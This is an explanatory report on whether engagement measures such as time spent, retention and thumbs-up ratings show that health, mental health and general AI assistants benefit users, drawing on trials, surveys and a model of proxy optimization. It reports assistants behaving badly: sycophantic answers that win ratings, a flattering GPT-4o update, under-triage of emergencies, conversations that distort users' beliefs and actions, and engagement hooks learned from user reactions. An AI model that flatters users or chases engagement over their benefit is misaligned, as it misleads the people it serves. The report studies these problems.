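Asking more questions helps only if the answers could change the advice, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask them. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* warns that looking for information online may delay urgently needed care. If someone describes crushing chest pain, the best conversation may be a single message telling them to call an ambulance.

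OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of 960 responses to written cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

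No patients took part in that test. OpenAI replied that people normally ask follow-up questions and give more context, according to Advisory Board (2026). Those exchanges could well improve the advice, but participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues could send as many messages as they liked and still left out symptoms. Advisory Board also quotes John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, who wants controlled trials before companies release tools for decisions that affect people's lives.

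### Are satisfied patients well-advised patients?

Time spent doesn't show whether an interview was careful or confused, so a company might ask people whether they were satisfied or would use the tool again. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared such answers with doctors' opinions. The analysis covered 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly gave each person either a plain chatbot or one that followed a set procedure of asking about their situation, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on the same model.

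| Rating | Structured chatbot | Plain chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient was satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Patient would probably use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Doctor judged every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

Patients and doctors both preferred the structured chatbot, so a company choosing between the two versions by patient satisfaction would have picked the one that doctors rated higher. But when Tan and colleagues compared ratings of the same conversation, they found no significant correlation between any of the patients' answers and any of the doctors' scores, so a patient's satisfaction was not a reliable sign of good advice.

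As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, the two results are compatible, but one comparison between two versions is too little to show that the version with higher satisfaction is generally better. The researchers found no correlation, but they tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so weaker ones may exist. Doctors also rated more than 90% of conversations as safe, so patients had few unsafe ones to notice or miss.

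These ratings also don't show whether the appointments went better. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a doctor or other clinician. About 70% of them in each group had raised the topics they had prepared.

### Reassurance that doesn't last

Repeated visits are especially hard to interpret when people have *health anxiety*, a persistent worry about having or developing a serious illness. Reassurance often calms the worry for a while, but when it returns, the person checks again, and the relief makes another check more likely. Psychologists call the online version of this cycle *cyberchondria*.

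Suppose Elena's doctor has told her that her headaches are harmless, but she asks an assistant about them for ten minutes every night for a week. Each conversation lowers her worry from 8 to 4 out of 10, but by the next evening it is back at 8. Ratings before and after each conversation would show a large benefit, and her retention would be perfect. Yet at the end of the week she is as worried as at the start, and may be less able to tolerate the doubt without asking.

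Worry can lead people to search, just as loneliness can lead them to use a companion chatbot, but searching may also add to the worry. A conversation about symptoms can introduce frightening possibilities the person had not considered. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, about two-thirds of the conditions that models named were not on the doctors' lists, and someone prone to worry may remember the most alarming one. The test for *SymptomAI* doesn't measure this effect, since a list of five diagnoses counts as accurate if one is right, however much the other four upset the reader.

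An experiment could randomly assign people with health anxiety to an assistant that answers the same question as often as they ask it, or to one that answers fully once and then helps them cope with the remaining doubt. It would have to measure worry both right after a conversation and days later. The trial of visit preparation can't provide this evidence because Tan and colleagues excluded people with known mental health disorders.

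People can have good reasons to return for health advice, such as a headache that has suddenly become much worse or a new medicine, so a company shouldn't assume that everyone who returns is anxious. Asking the same question again with no new symptoms is a better sign of anxiety than the number of visits.

### How much use does treatment need?

Low use is a problem for mental health apps, because a program that teaches people to manage depression or anxiety can't work if they never use it. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that as few as 3% of people still use some popular mental health apps after 30 days.

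However, more use isn't always better. Digital health researchers use the term *effective engagement* to mean enough use of the right kind to achieve the intended result. One person may need only two sessions with an app to learn a technique for falling asleep, and then practice it without the app. Another may chat to the app every night about a bad day but never try the exercises that could help. The second person spends more time on the app and visits it more often, but only the first has engaged effectively.

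Linardon and colleagues reviewed 28 studies from randomized trials of apps for depression and anxiety to look for a *dose–response* relationship, which is a relation between the amount of treatment and its effect. Thirteen of the studies gave enough detail to combine. In these, people who used the apps more improved more, but the correlation was only 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21), so differences in use accounted for less than 3% of the differences in improvement. Seven other studies reported no significant relationship but gave no figures. When the researchers counted these as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11.

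The correlation was 0.19 for the number of activities people completed, 0.17 for time in the app, 0.12 for sessions and 0.11 for days of use. This order is consistent with doing the exercises mattering most, but the differences are small, and the figure for time comes from only three studies and the figure for days from only two. Few of the apps in the review included a chatbot.

These correlations come from the people who received an app in each trial, who were not randomly assigned to use it more or less. Linardon and colleagues point out that people may use an app more because they are already benefiting from it, and they call for trials that randomly assign different amounts of use.

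### More use without more relief

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether higher use leads to better results. The researchers randomly gave 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic Care, a therapy app with an AI chatbot, or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both taught the same course in cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The workbook presented it as text with blank boxes, while the app's chatbot adapted it to the person's problems.

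| Average over six weeks | AI app | Workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total minutes | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety (21-point scale) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression (27-point scale) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People engaged with the app for almost four times as long as with the workbook, but neither difference in symptom relief between the two was statistically significant.

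Within both groups, however, people who spent longer with their materials improved faster. Heavier users' anxiety fell about 0.15 points a week more than lighter users', or roughly 0.9 points more over the six weeks. A company with only this comparison would probably have expected the app to relieve anxiety better than the workbook. McFadyen and colleagues take the faster improvement as a sign that the materials helped. But motivated people may study more and recover faster, and early progress may encourage people to continue.

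Users may also have spent the extra minutes on less helpful features. App users who did more "guided sessions", which explored a problem and then led to a suitable exercise, had faster improvements in anxiety and daily functioning. Sending more messages in the app's open-ended chat did not significantly predict improvement in any outcome. This fits the idea of effective engagement, although users chose which features to use.

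The trial doesn't show whether a larger dose would have helped, because even app users opened their materials fewer than ten times on average, while the researchers had suggested four sessions a week, or 24 in total. About 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook, so the logs missed some of their reading. The trial also had no untreated group, so both groups might have improved just as much without any materials. Limbic, which makes the app, ran the trial with university researchers, and it's to their credit that they reported this result plainly.

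A chatbot called Therabot has done better, though against an easier comparison. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a trial that randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot group used it for four weeks with regular prompts, then for four more without them. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalized anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders.

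Those percentages include any recovery that would have happened anyway, but users also improved significantly more than the 104 people on the waiting list. Some of that difference may come from receiving attention and expecting to get better, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

Users spent an average of six hours with Therabot, which the study's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, compares to about eight therapy sessions. The trial measured the effect of access to the chatbot at that level of use, but not whether three hours would have been enough or twelve would have been better. Dartmouth also reports that people used it more at times when they were likely to be unwell, such as the middle of the night. A person may most need support at 3 a.m., but more use at that hour wouldn't suggest that their health is improving.

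### Four measures of use in one app

One of the most detailed comparisons of usage measures concerns Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot. The company paid the third a stipend for the research, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from several organizations, including Slingshot.

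Participants answered one question about each outcome when they started and again four weeks later. The questions covered life satisfaction, relationships, sleep, and how many days participants had left home in the past week, a simple measure of activity. Another asked about *working alliance*, the sense that a patient and therapist, or here a user and Ash, are working toward goals they agree on.

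All five measures improved. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People left home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83. The researchers also asked whether people believed they had special abilities that others lacked, in case flattery from the chatbot had inflated their self-image, and found no change.

The next table shows how well each measure of use predicted people's answers at week 4, after adjusting for their first answers. Each figure is the percentage of the remaining variation that the measure explained. An asterisk marks results that were significant after correcting for multiple tests.

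| Outcome | Active days | Sessions | Messages | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | 1.05* | 0.97* | 0.27 | 0.86* |
| Relationships | 1.15* | 1.00* | 0.14 | 0.92* |
| Sleep | 1.11* | 0.88* | 0.19 | 0.71* |
| Days leaving home | 0.64* | 0.76* | 0.22 | 0.58* |
| Working alliance | 2.15* | 1.91* | 1.63* | 1.98* |

Active days, sessions and minutes predicted every outcome, but the number of messages predicted only working alliance. People who wrote more felt more strongly that they and Ash were working together, but their lives had not clearly improved more. If that pattern holds up, training a chatbot to draw out more messages could strengthen users' bond with it without helping them in any other way.

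Even the best predictors were weak. Ten more active days in the month were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. For active days, the figures in the table for life satisfaction, relationships and sleep correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1, close to the cautious estimate in the review by Linardon and colleagues.

Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that regular use may matter more than long conversations, and that encouraging people to return may help more than encouraging them to talk at length. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the data support it less well than the statistically significant results suggest. The researchers tested each measure separately, so they can't say whether active days still matter among people who spend the same number of minutes. Minutes also predicted the outcomes, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between regular use and total use.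 Minutes may not be a good measure of conversation either, since sessions averaged about 69 minutes but only 24 messages from the user, which suggests that the app was often open while nobody was using it.

The lack of a control group is a larger problem. People tend to look for support when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later without it, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If someone's life satisfaction normally varies between 4 and 6, and they download an app in a week when it is 4, the next measurement will probably be higher even if the app does nothing. An earlier pilot with 305 adults by Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Slingshot, also had no control group. The Ash study is useful for deciding which measures deserve a proper trial, but it can't show that Ash improved anyone's life.

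### Leaving because it worked, leaving because it didn't

The Ash study included only people who answered the week 4 survey, and these respondents had used the app more than a random sample of its users. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that people may leave because they are doing especially badly or because they feel well and no longer need support. These two reasons for leaving distort the link between use and benefit in opposite directions.

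In an invented example, two programs each start with 100 people, and improvement is measured in points on a ten-point well-being scale.

| What happens | Program A | Program B | Improvement per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recover quickly and leave after a week | 30 people | 10 people | 4 |
| Get no help and leave after a week | 30 people | 50 people | 0 |
| Stay for four weeks | 40 people | 40 people | 1 |

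Both programs retain 40% of their users, and a survey of those who remain would show an average improvement of 1 point in each. Yet across everyone who started, the average improvement is 1.6 points in program A and only 0.8 in program B, because people who left improved by an average of 2 points in A and about 0.7 in B. Staying longer would therefore appear harmful in A and helpful in B, but neither pattern shows what an extra week would do for a particular person.

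People who stay in a program also change how much they use it. Heavy use can look harmful because someone who is getting worse may open a chatbot more often at night. It can also look beneficial, since someone who is making progress may have the energy to do another exercise.

The simplest remedy is to follow up with everyone who started and ask those who left why they did. For a stronger test, researchers could randomly offer people either four or eight weeks of a program, then compare everyone in the two groups some months later. They could also randomly vary what people are encouraged to do, such as exercises for half of them and open conversation for the other half.

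Until such trials exist, a company can at least look at usage and symptoms together. If someone's depression score has fallen from 15 to 4 and they stop opening the app, a message urging them to come back does more for the company's retention than for the user. If the score is still 15 when they stop, the company has reason to offer them something else, such as a human therapist.

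## Does time with a general-purpose assistant track benefit?

A company with a mental health app can compare use with symptoms because most people open the app for the same reason. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no single outcome to compare with use, because people turn to them for many reasons. In one evening, a person may ask about algebra, a rash and a breakup, and the total time spent combines all three.

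### One total for many uses

A single total can hide strong relationships that point in opposite directions. Suppose people use an assistant only to practice algebra and to seek reassurance about their health. Each extra minute of practice a day raises their benefit by 0.02 points, and each extra minute of reassurance lowers it by 0.03. When one person's total is ten minutes higher than another's, the difference consists, on average, of six minutes of practice and four of reassurance. The expected difference in benefit is then

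6 × 0.02 − 4 × 0.03 = 0

A survey of these users would show no relationship between total time and benefit, even though both uses affect benefit. A feature that added ten minutes of reassurance would lower benefit by 0.3 points, and one that added ten minutes of practice would raise it by 0.2. The company might wrongly conclude from the survey that extra time is harmless.

Real assistants have many more uses, and the common ones account for most of the total time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even if those personal conversations did a lot of good or harm, total minutes would barely reflect it.

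### Minutes and well-being among Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) compares people's answers about their lives with logs of how they used Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, and 624 of them answered again in September. Respondents rated their life satisfaction, capability (how able they feel), self-knowledge (how well they know their own mind) and relationships.

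Time spent chatting was almost unrelated to all four. The same was true of active days, the number of conversations and how long people had used Claude, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower well-being, though these groups were small.

With about 2,000 people, chance alone rarely produces a correlation of more than about 0.04 in either direction. A relationship as strong as the one for the mental health chatbot Ash, where active days correlated at roughly 0.1 with later life satisfaction, would probably have been visible. But a mix of helpful and harmful uses would also produce a correlation near zero.

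There are some signs of such mixing. People who spent more time with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. People who felt more capable also used Claude more for work. Men who devoted a larger share of their conversations to emotional support tended to feel less capable. There was no clear relationship among women, but the difference between men and women was not significant. None of this shows what caused what. People with higher incomes may both afford more Claude Code and be happier with their lives, and people who already feel capable may take on more ambitious work.

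*Intentional use*, Anthropic's term for using AI deliberately and feeling in control of it, was a much better predictor. In March, 86% of participants described their use of AI as a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. Intentional use had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge, but only about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

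The contrast with minutes is partly a result of how Anthropic measured each. People reported both their intentional use and their well-being in the same survey, and some people rate themselves generously on everything. Minutes come from a log, so they don't have that bias. When the researchers adjusted for it, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened.

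The questions also overlap. One self-knowledge item asks whether people rely on their own judgment when making decisions, and those who say they do will probably also say that they decide for themselves when to use AI. Well-being could also affect use, as when a person who feels cut off from their friends opens Claude without thinking instead of calling one of them. Still, asking about habit or control gives a company information that its logs lack, much as asking gamers about the place of gaming in their lives was more informative than counting their hours.

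### Who felt less capable

Capability was the only one of the four measures that changed significantly between March and September. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, with the largest drop on a statement about continually building new knowledge and skills. Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27, three times the average drop.

Heavier use of Claude doesn't seem to explain the drop in how capable people felt. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that people whose use increased felt slightly more capable by September. Many young people start a course or a job that month, and being new to something can make anyone feel less capable. Without a comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, nobody can tell how much that feeling would have fallen anyway.

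Anthropic also interviewed 535 people about their skills. Huxiu reports that 80% said they had improved or gained a skill, while 15% said at least one skill had deteriorated. Among those aged 18 to 24, 25% reported a deterioration, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over.

The same use of Claude could have opposite results for different people. Interviewees mentioned writing code line by line 125 times. They described it as a skill they had gained in 31% of these mentions, one they had handed over to AI in 32%, and one that was deteriorating in 17%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners can now get into programming while experienced programmers practice less, but a log would record both groups' use as time spent on code.

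How capable people feel may not be a good guide to what they can do. Some reliance on AI was involved in 69% of the descriptions of new skills. People who had handed over a skill or lost one did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did, perhaps because they counted what they could do with AI as their own ability. Anthropic didn't test what they could do without AI, though several of the learning trials did test this.

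The study has other weaknesses. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic wrote its own survey questions and that only 28% of the March group answered the second survey. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy" to use validated measures, and he questioned whether the results apply to other people. If dissatisfied users dropped out, the results could look better than they should. ifeng describes the participants as active, paying users, so the sample may also have been favorable from the start, since people who get little from Claude are unlikely to keep paying for it.

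Anthropic also has an interest in finding that heavy use is harmless, because it sells more when people use AI more. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out this conflict but said that the results matched his own observations. The company also reported the fall in capability, even though that result is unflattering. Faisal contrasts the study with Harvard-led research in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. Both results could be right, because everyone in Anthropic's survey already used AI, and people with depression may be more likely to turn to it.

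### Two weeks without an assistant

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment to test what users' lives would be like without an assistant, which a survey of users can't show. The 625 participants were people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

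Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes. The table gives the effects of the longer break in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of outcomes tested.

| Outcome | During the 14 days | Two weeks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10* | −0.16* |
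| Social support | +0.10* | Not measured |
| In-person contact | +0.18* | Not measured |
| Emotional state | No significant effect | +0.08 |
| Broader psychological well-being | No significant effect | +0.07 |
| Feeling competent | No significant effect at the end | +0.18* |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant effect at the end | +0.18* |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state, but an effect as small as the one from leaving Facebook in 2020, 0.06 standard deviations, would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size.

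People in the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened as the break went on. Of their responses about how their social lives had changed, 42.3% mentioned little or no change and 41.5% mentioned an improvement. In 7.7%, people said they had turned to others for something they would normally have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or coming up with ideas with colleagues.

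The trial measured only part of what people lost by going without ChatGPT. Time spent working did not change significantly, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much people got done or how well they did it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to be productive, so the trial can't show whether they were better off overall without it. Someone might have felt a little less lonely but fallen behind at work. Zhao and colleagues call for assistants that support contact between people. They don't recommend giving up AI.

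Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has just spent two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly, though the comparison group's one-day break should have reduced this problem. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, possibly because they could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Estimates that corrected for the uneven dropout were similar. About 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI against the rules, so the effect of a complete break may be larger.

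The later results come from 442 people. They are harder to explain, because ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups by then, even though the 14-day group reported using AI less. If the lasting fall in loneliness is real, people may have kept up the habit of asking one another for help. OpenAI partly funded the research through a grant that helped pay participants. Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the main result is not one the company would have hoped for.

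### How the two studies fit together

Daily minutes did not track benefit in either study. Anthropic found that heavier users were no worse off than lighter ones. Zhao and colleagues found that people who spent more time with AI each day did not become less lonely than others when they stopped using it. Heavy and light users of Facebook had also gained about equally from leaving it in 2020. Participants in the ChatGPT trial estimated their own time, though, and errors could hide a modest difference.

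Time spent with an assistant may matter so little because loneliness depends on which contacts the assistant replaces. Suppose Farah spends six minutes a day asking an assistant three quick questions that she used to ask her colleagues, while Goran spends two hours with it on code that he would otherwise write alone. Goran uses the assistant for much longer, but only Farah has lost any contact with people.

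Anthropic's interviews also contain some evidence of this. Of 578 people who discussed their relationships, 7% said they had begun asking AI for help instead of other people, and 4% had replaced some of their emotional exchanges with others with AI use. But 48% said AI had not changed their relationships, and average relationship ratings did not change significantly over the six months.

Anthropic's data could not show a harm that all regular users share. If using an assistant every day made everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, regardless of how long they used it, light and heavy users would still look alike. Only a comparison with people who had stopped using it would reveal the harm. For the same reason, the music studies separated whether people listened from how long they listened, though in those studies the benefit seemed to come from starting to listen.

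Studies differ on whether people who have used an assistant for longer benefit more. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, possibly because AI had become a bigger part of their routines. Anthropic found that longer-term Claude users had about the same well-being as newer users. Both results could hold if people who took up AI early had more friends to begin with, which would mask a harm that grew over time. But the result from Zhao and colleagues' trial comes from a subgroup analysis and should be replicated before a company relies on it.

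The people in the two studies also differ. Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who would miss an assistant most, just as the Facebook trials left out the platform's most devoted users. Neither study supports treating extra minutes as a benefit or as a harm. Making an assistant slower or more annoying to use would not make anyone less lonely unless it led them to other people.

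### What earns a thumbs-up

User ratings of individual answers are a more specific measure than minutes spent. A company can compare ratings within one kind of conversation, so it doesn't have to mix ratings of algebra help with ratings of breakup advice. But people tend to rate an answer highly when it agrees with them.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later explained that the rewards it had added in training, including users' ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Ratings and return visits had both favored the update, but the return visits did not independently confirm the ratings, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may both press the thumbs-up button and come back the next day.

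Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how an AI's agreement affects people who ask it for advice. The 11 language models they examined endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then randomly assigned 1,604 participants across two experiments to receive sycophantic or less sycophantic answers. In one experiment, participants talked with a model about a real conflict in their own lives.

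People who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two versions by ratings or by intention to return would have chosen the sycophantic one.

This is strong evidence about ratings because the researchers randomly varied the answers and measured something other than approval. It is weaker evidence about lasting harm, because the researchers recorded people's intentions instead of what happened to the friendships, and wanting to apologize is not always a benefit when some people are in the right. Zhao and colleagues also cite a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) whose main finding is its title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over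 time*. If that is right, flattery could raise an assistant's ratings while making its users' conversations with other people less rewarding.

Sycophancy in assistants can be reduced. In the spring of 2026, according to Huxiu, 8% of women's conversations in Anthropic's well-being study contained a clearly sycophantic reply, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September these shares had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own work on the problem. Much of the spring gap came from differences in the kinds of conversation women and men had. Measured per user, the gap shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3 when the researchers accounted for these differences. People who felt more capable also received fewer sycophantic replies, though this may reflect their greater use of Claude for work.

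### Ratings before and after people act

In the most serious cases, an assistant's agreement can change what someone believes or does. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) covers about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form less accurate beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments they don't really hold (value judgment distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion). A Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its classifications against human labels.

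Suppose someone asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. Claude could distort the person's beliefs by confirming the suspicion without question, their values by telling them to put self-protection before communication, and their actions by drafting a hostile message that they send unchanged.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and one in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type. The rates also depended heavily on the topic, and the next table gives approximate figures for some topics. One conversation can belong to several topics, and "acted on" means the user appeared to have adopted the belief or followed the advice.

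| Topic | Share of conversations | Potentially disempowering | Acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | 40% | Near 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Education and career | 38% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5.6% | 0.34% |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 6.2% | 0.65% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 9.5% | 0.57% |

Software and career questions, where the problem hardly arises, would dominate an average over all conversations. This is the same mixing problem, and it affects ratings as well as minutes if a company looks only at the overall average. Training on ratings can still affect the rare conversations where the problem does arise, because a model can learn to respond differently to different topics. It might learn to give a programmer working code and to take the user's side after an argument, because both earn approval.

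Anthropic then examined conversations that users had rated. For all three types, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users asked Claude what to do or told it to write a message for them, without being pushed to, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

In conversations with signs of actual value judgment or action distortion, where people appeared to have acted, the share of positive ratings fell below the baseline. Some users had sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote afterwards that they regretted it instantly or that the words didn't sound like them. A user who gave a thumbs-up when Claude drafted the message couldn't yet know how the other person would reply.

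Anthropic compared different conversations, so its evidence doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. Users probably choose to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. Anthropic could mostly identify only the potential for harm, since it saw conversations and not what happened in people's lives. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't tell whether behavior changed or different people began to leave ratings.

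Reality distortion was the exception to the lower ratings. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favorably, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Asking for a rating a week later might therefore reveal that someone regrets sending a message, but it would miss a conspiracy theory they still believe. To find those cases, a company has to check whether the assistant's answers were true.

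## Which objectives may an assistant optimize?

A company that knows its ratings can mislead it still has to train its assistant on something. It could optimize less for a proxy in domains where that proxy is less valid. Thumbs-up ratings might then shape how the assistant writes code but not how it advises someone after a breakup. Simple mathematics supports this principle, but also shows that validity isn't the only thing that matters.

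### What choosing by a proxy does to benefit

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an assistant, measures how each affects a proxy such as return visits, and releases the one with the highest score. Assume that the effects on the proxy and on benefit are jointly normal across versions, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how one changes with the other on average. The expected benefit of the winner, compared with an average version, is then

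expected gain = r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the two effects across versions, and m(n) is how far the best of n versions lies above the average on the proxy, in standard deviations. For 20 versions, m is about 1.87. Each standard deviation on the proxy corresponds to an expected r standard deviations of benefit, so the expected gain is about 1.87r standard deviations.

| Correlation r | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 1,000 |
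| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | +0.70 | +1.12 | +1.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.56 | −0.97 |

When a proxy is bad, searching more thoroughly for versions of an assistant that score well on it does more harm. Training therefore needs special care. It adjusts a model many thousands of times toward whatever earns a reward, which is a far more thorough search than a team makes by comparing 20 versions.

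These standard deviations describe differences between versions, not between people. If versions typically differ by 0.02 standard deviations of users' well-being, the loss of 0.56 in the table is about 0.01 standard deviations of users' well-being. No single user would notice a loss that small, but it affects every user, and the company may repeat the mistake with each release.

As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, r has to be estimated by comparing versions, because comparing heavy users with light users can give the opposite sign. If measurement error in the tests has the same variance as the true effects on the proxy, the gain of 1.12 shrinks to 0.79 and the loss of 0.56 to 0.40, because the team often picks a version that scored well by chance.

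A correlation of 0.6 may be optimistic. The best combined metric that Tripuraneni and colleagues found for a recommendation system had a quality of 0.30, which would give a gain of 0.56, and their goal was a long-term metric rather than users' well-being. Most studies of AI assistants compare people with each other, or at most two versions of an assistant, so r is still largely a guess in any one domain.

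### How an average hides harm

Suppose r is 0.6 for 70% of an assistant's use, such as coding and editing, and −0.3 for the other 30%, such as personal advice. If the team chooses the best of 20 versions separately for each kind of use, the average gain is

0.7 × 1.12 + 0.3 × (−0.56) = 0.62

People who came for advice would be worse off by 0.56, but a company that looked only at this average would conclude that its proxy worked. If it had left the advice part of the assistant alone, the average gain would have been higher, at 0.78.

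Averaging also lets better answers about spreadsheets offset worse advice about marriages, even when different people receive them. If harm from the marriage advice is severe, a company may have good reason to avoid it even if that lowers the average.

A negative r is not enough reason to release the version with the lowest score. Doing so would produce a gain of 0.56 in this model, but a low score can also come from changes that help nobody, like the slow-loading app in the earlier example.

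### Why a valid proxy can become invalid

The correlation itself can change as a company keeps optimizing. Suppose that versions of an assistant differ in two independent ways. Greater usefulness raises both time spent and benefit. Greater pull, such as a habit of ending every reply with a tempting question, raises time spent by the same amount but lowers benefit. The correlation between time spent and benefit is then

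r = (U − P) / (U + P)

where U is the variance in usefulness across versions and P is the variance in pull. At first there are many useful improvements to make. If U is four times P, the correlation is 0.6.

After several rounds, the team has made most of the useful changes, so new versions differ less in usefulness. When U falls to 0.54 times P, the correlation is −0.3. Nobody has changed the metric, and the team may still be relying on a careful study that found a correlation of 0.6.

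The versions also differ less by this stage, so each bad choice loses less than the first good one gained. Measured in first-round units, the first choice added 1.12 and each later one subtracts about 0.31, so four such rounds would more than cancel the original gain.

In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, slightly more gripping content also helped people at first and then hurt them. A strong search can also find behavior that was too rare in the old data to affect the correlation, such as the repeated goodbyes that Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions. A company therefore needs to keep measuring r, and should trust an old estimate less the further the product has moved from the versions used to estimate it.

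### Four ways to use a proxy

A company has more choices than optimizing a proxy or ignoring it.

| Option | What the company does | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize | Trains on the proxy, or releases the version that raises it most | Many past tests show a clearly positive r, and mistakes do little harm |
| Add guardrails | Does the same, but rejects versions that worsen a separate measure of benefit | r is probably positive but may fall |
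| Monitor | Investigates unexpected changes, but never counts a rise as a success | r is near zero or unknown |
| Forbid | Keeps the proxy out of rewards, release decisions and staff goals | r is probably negative, or mistakes do severe harm |

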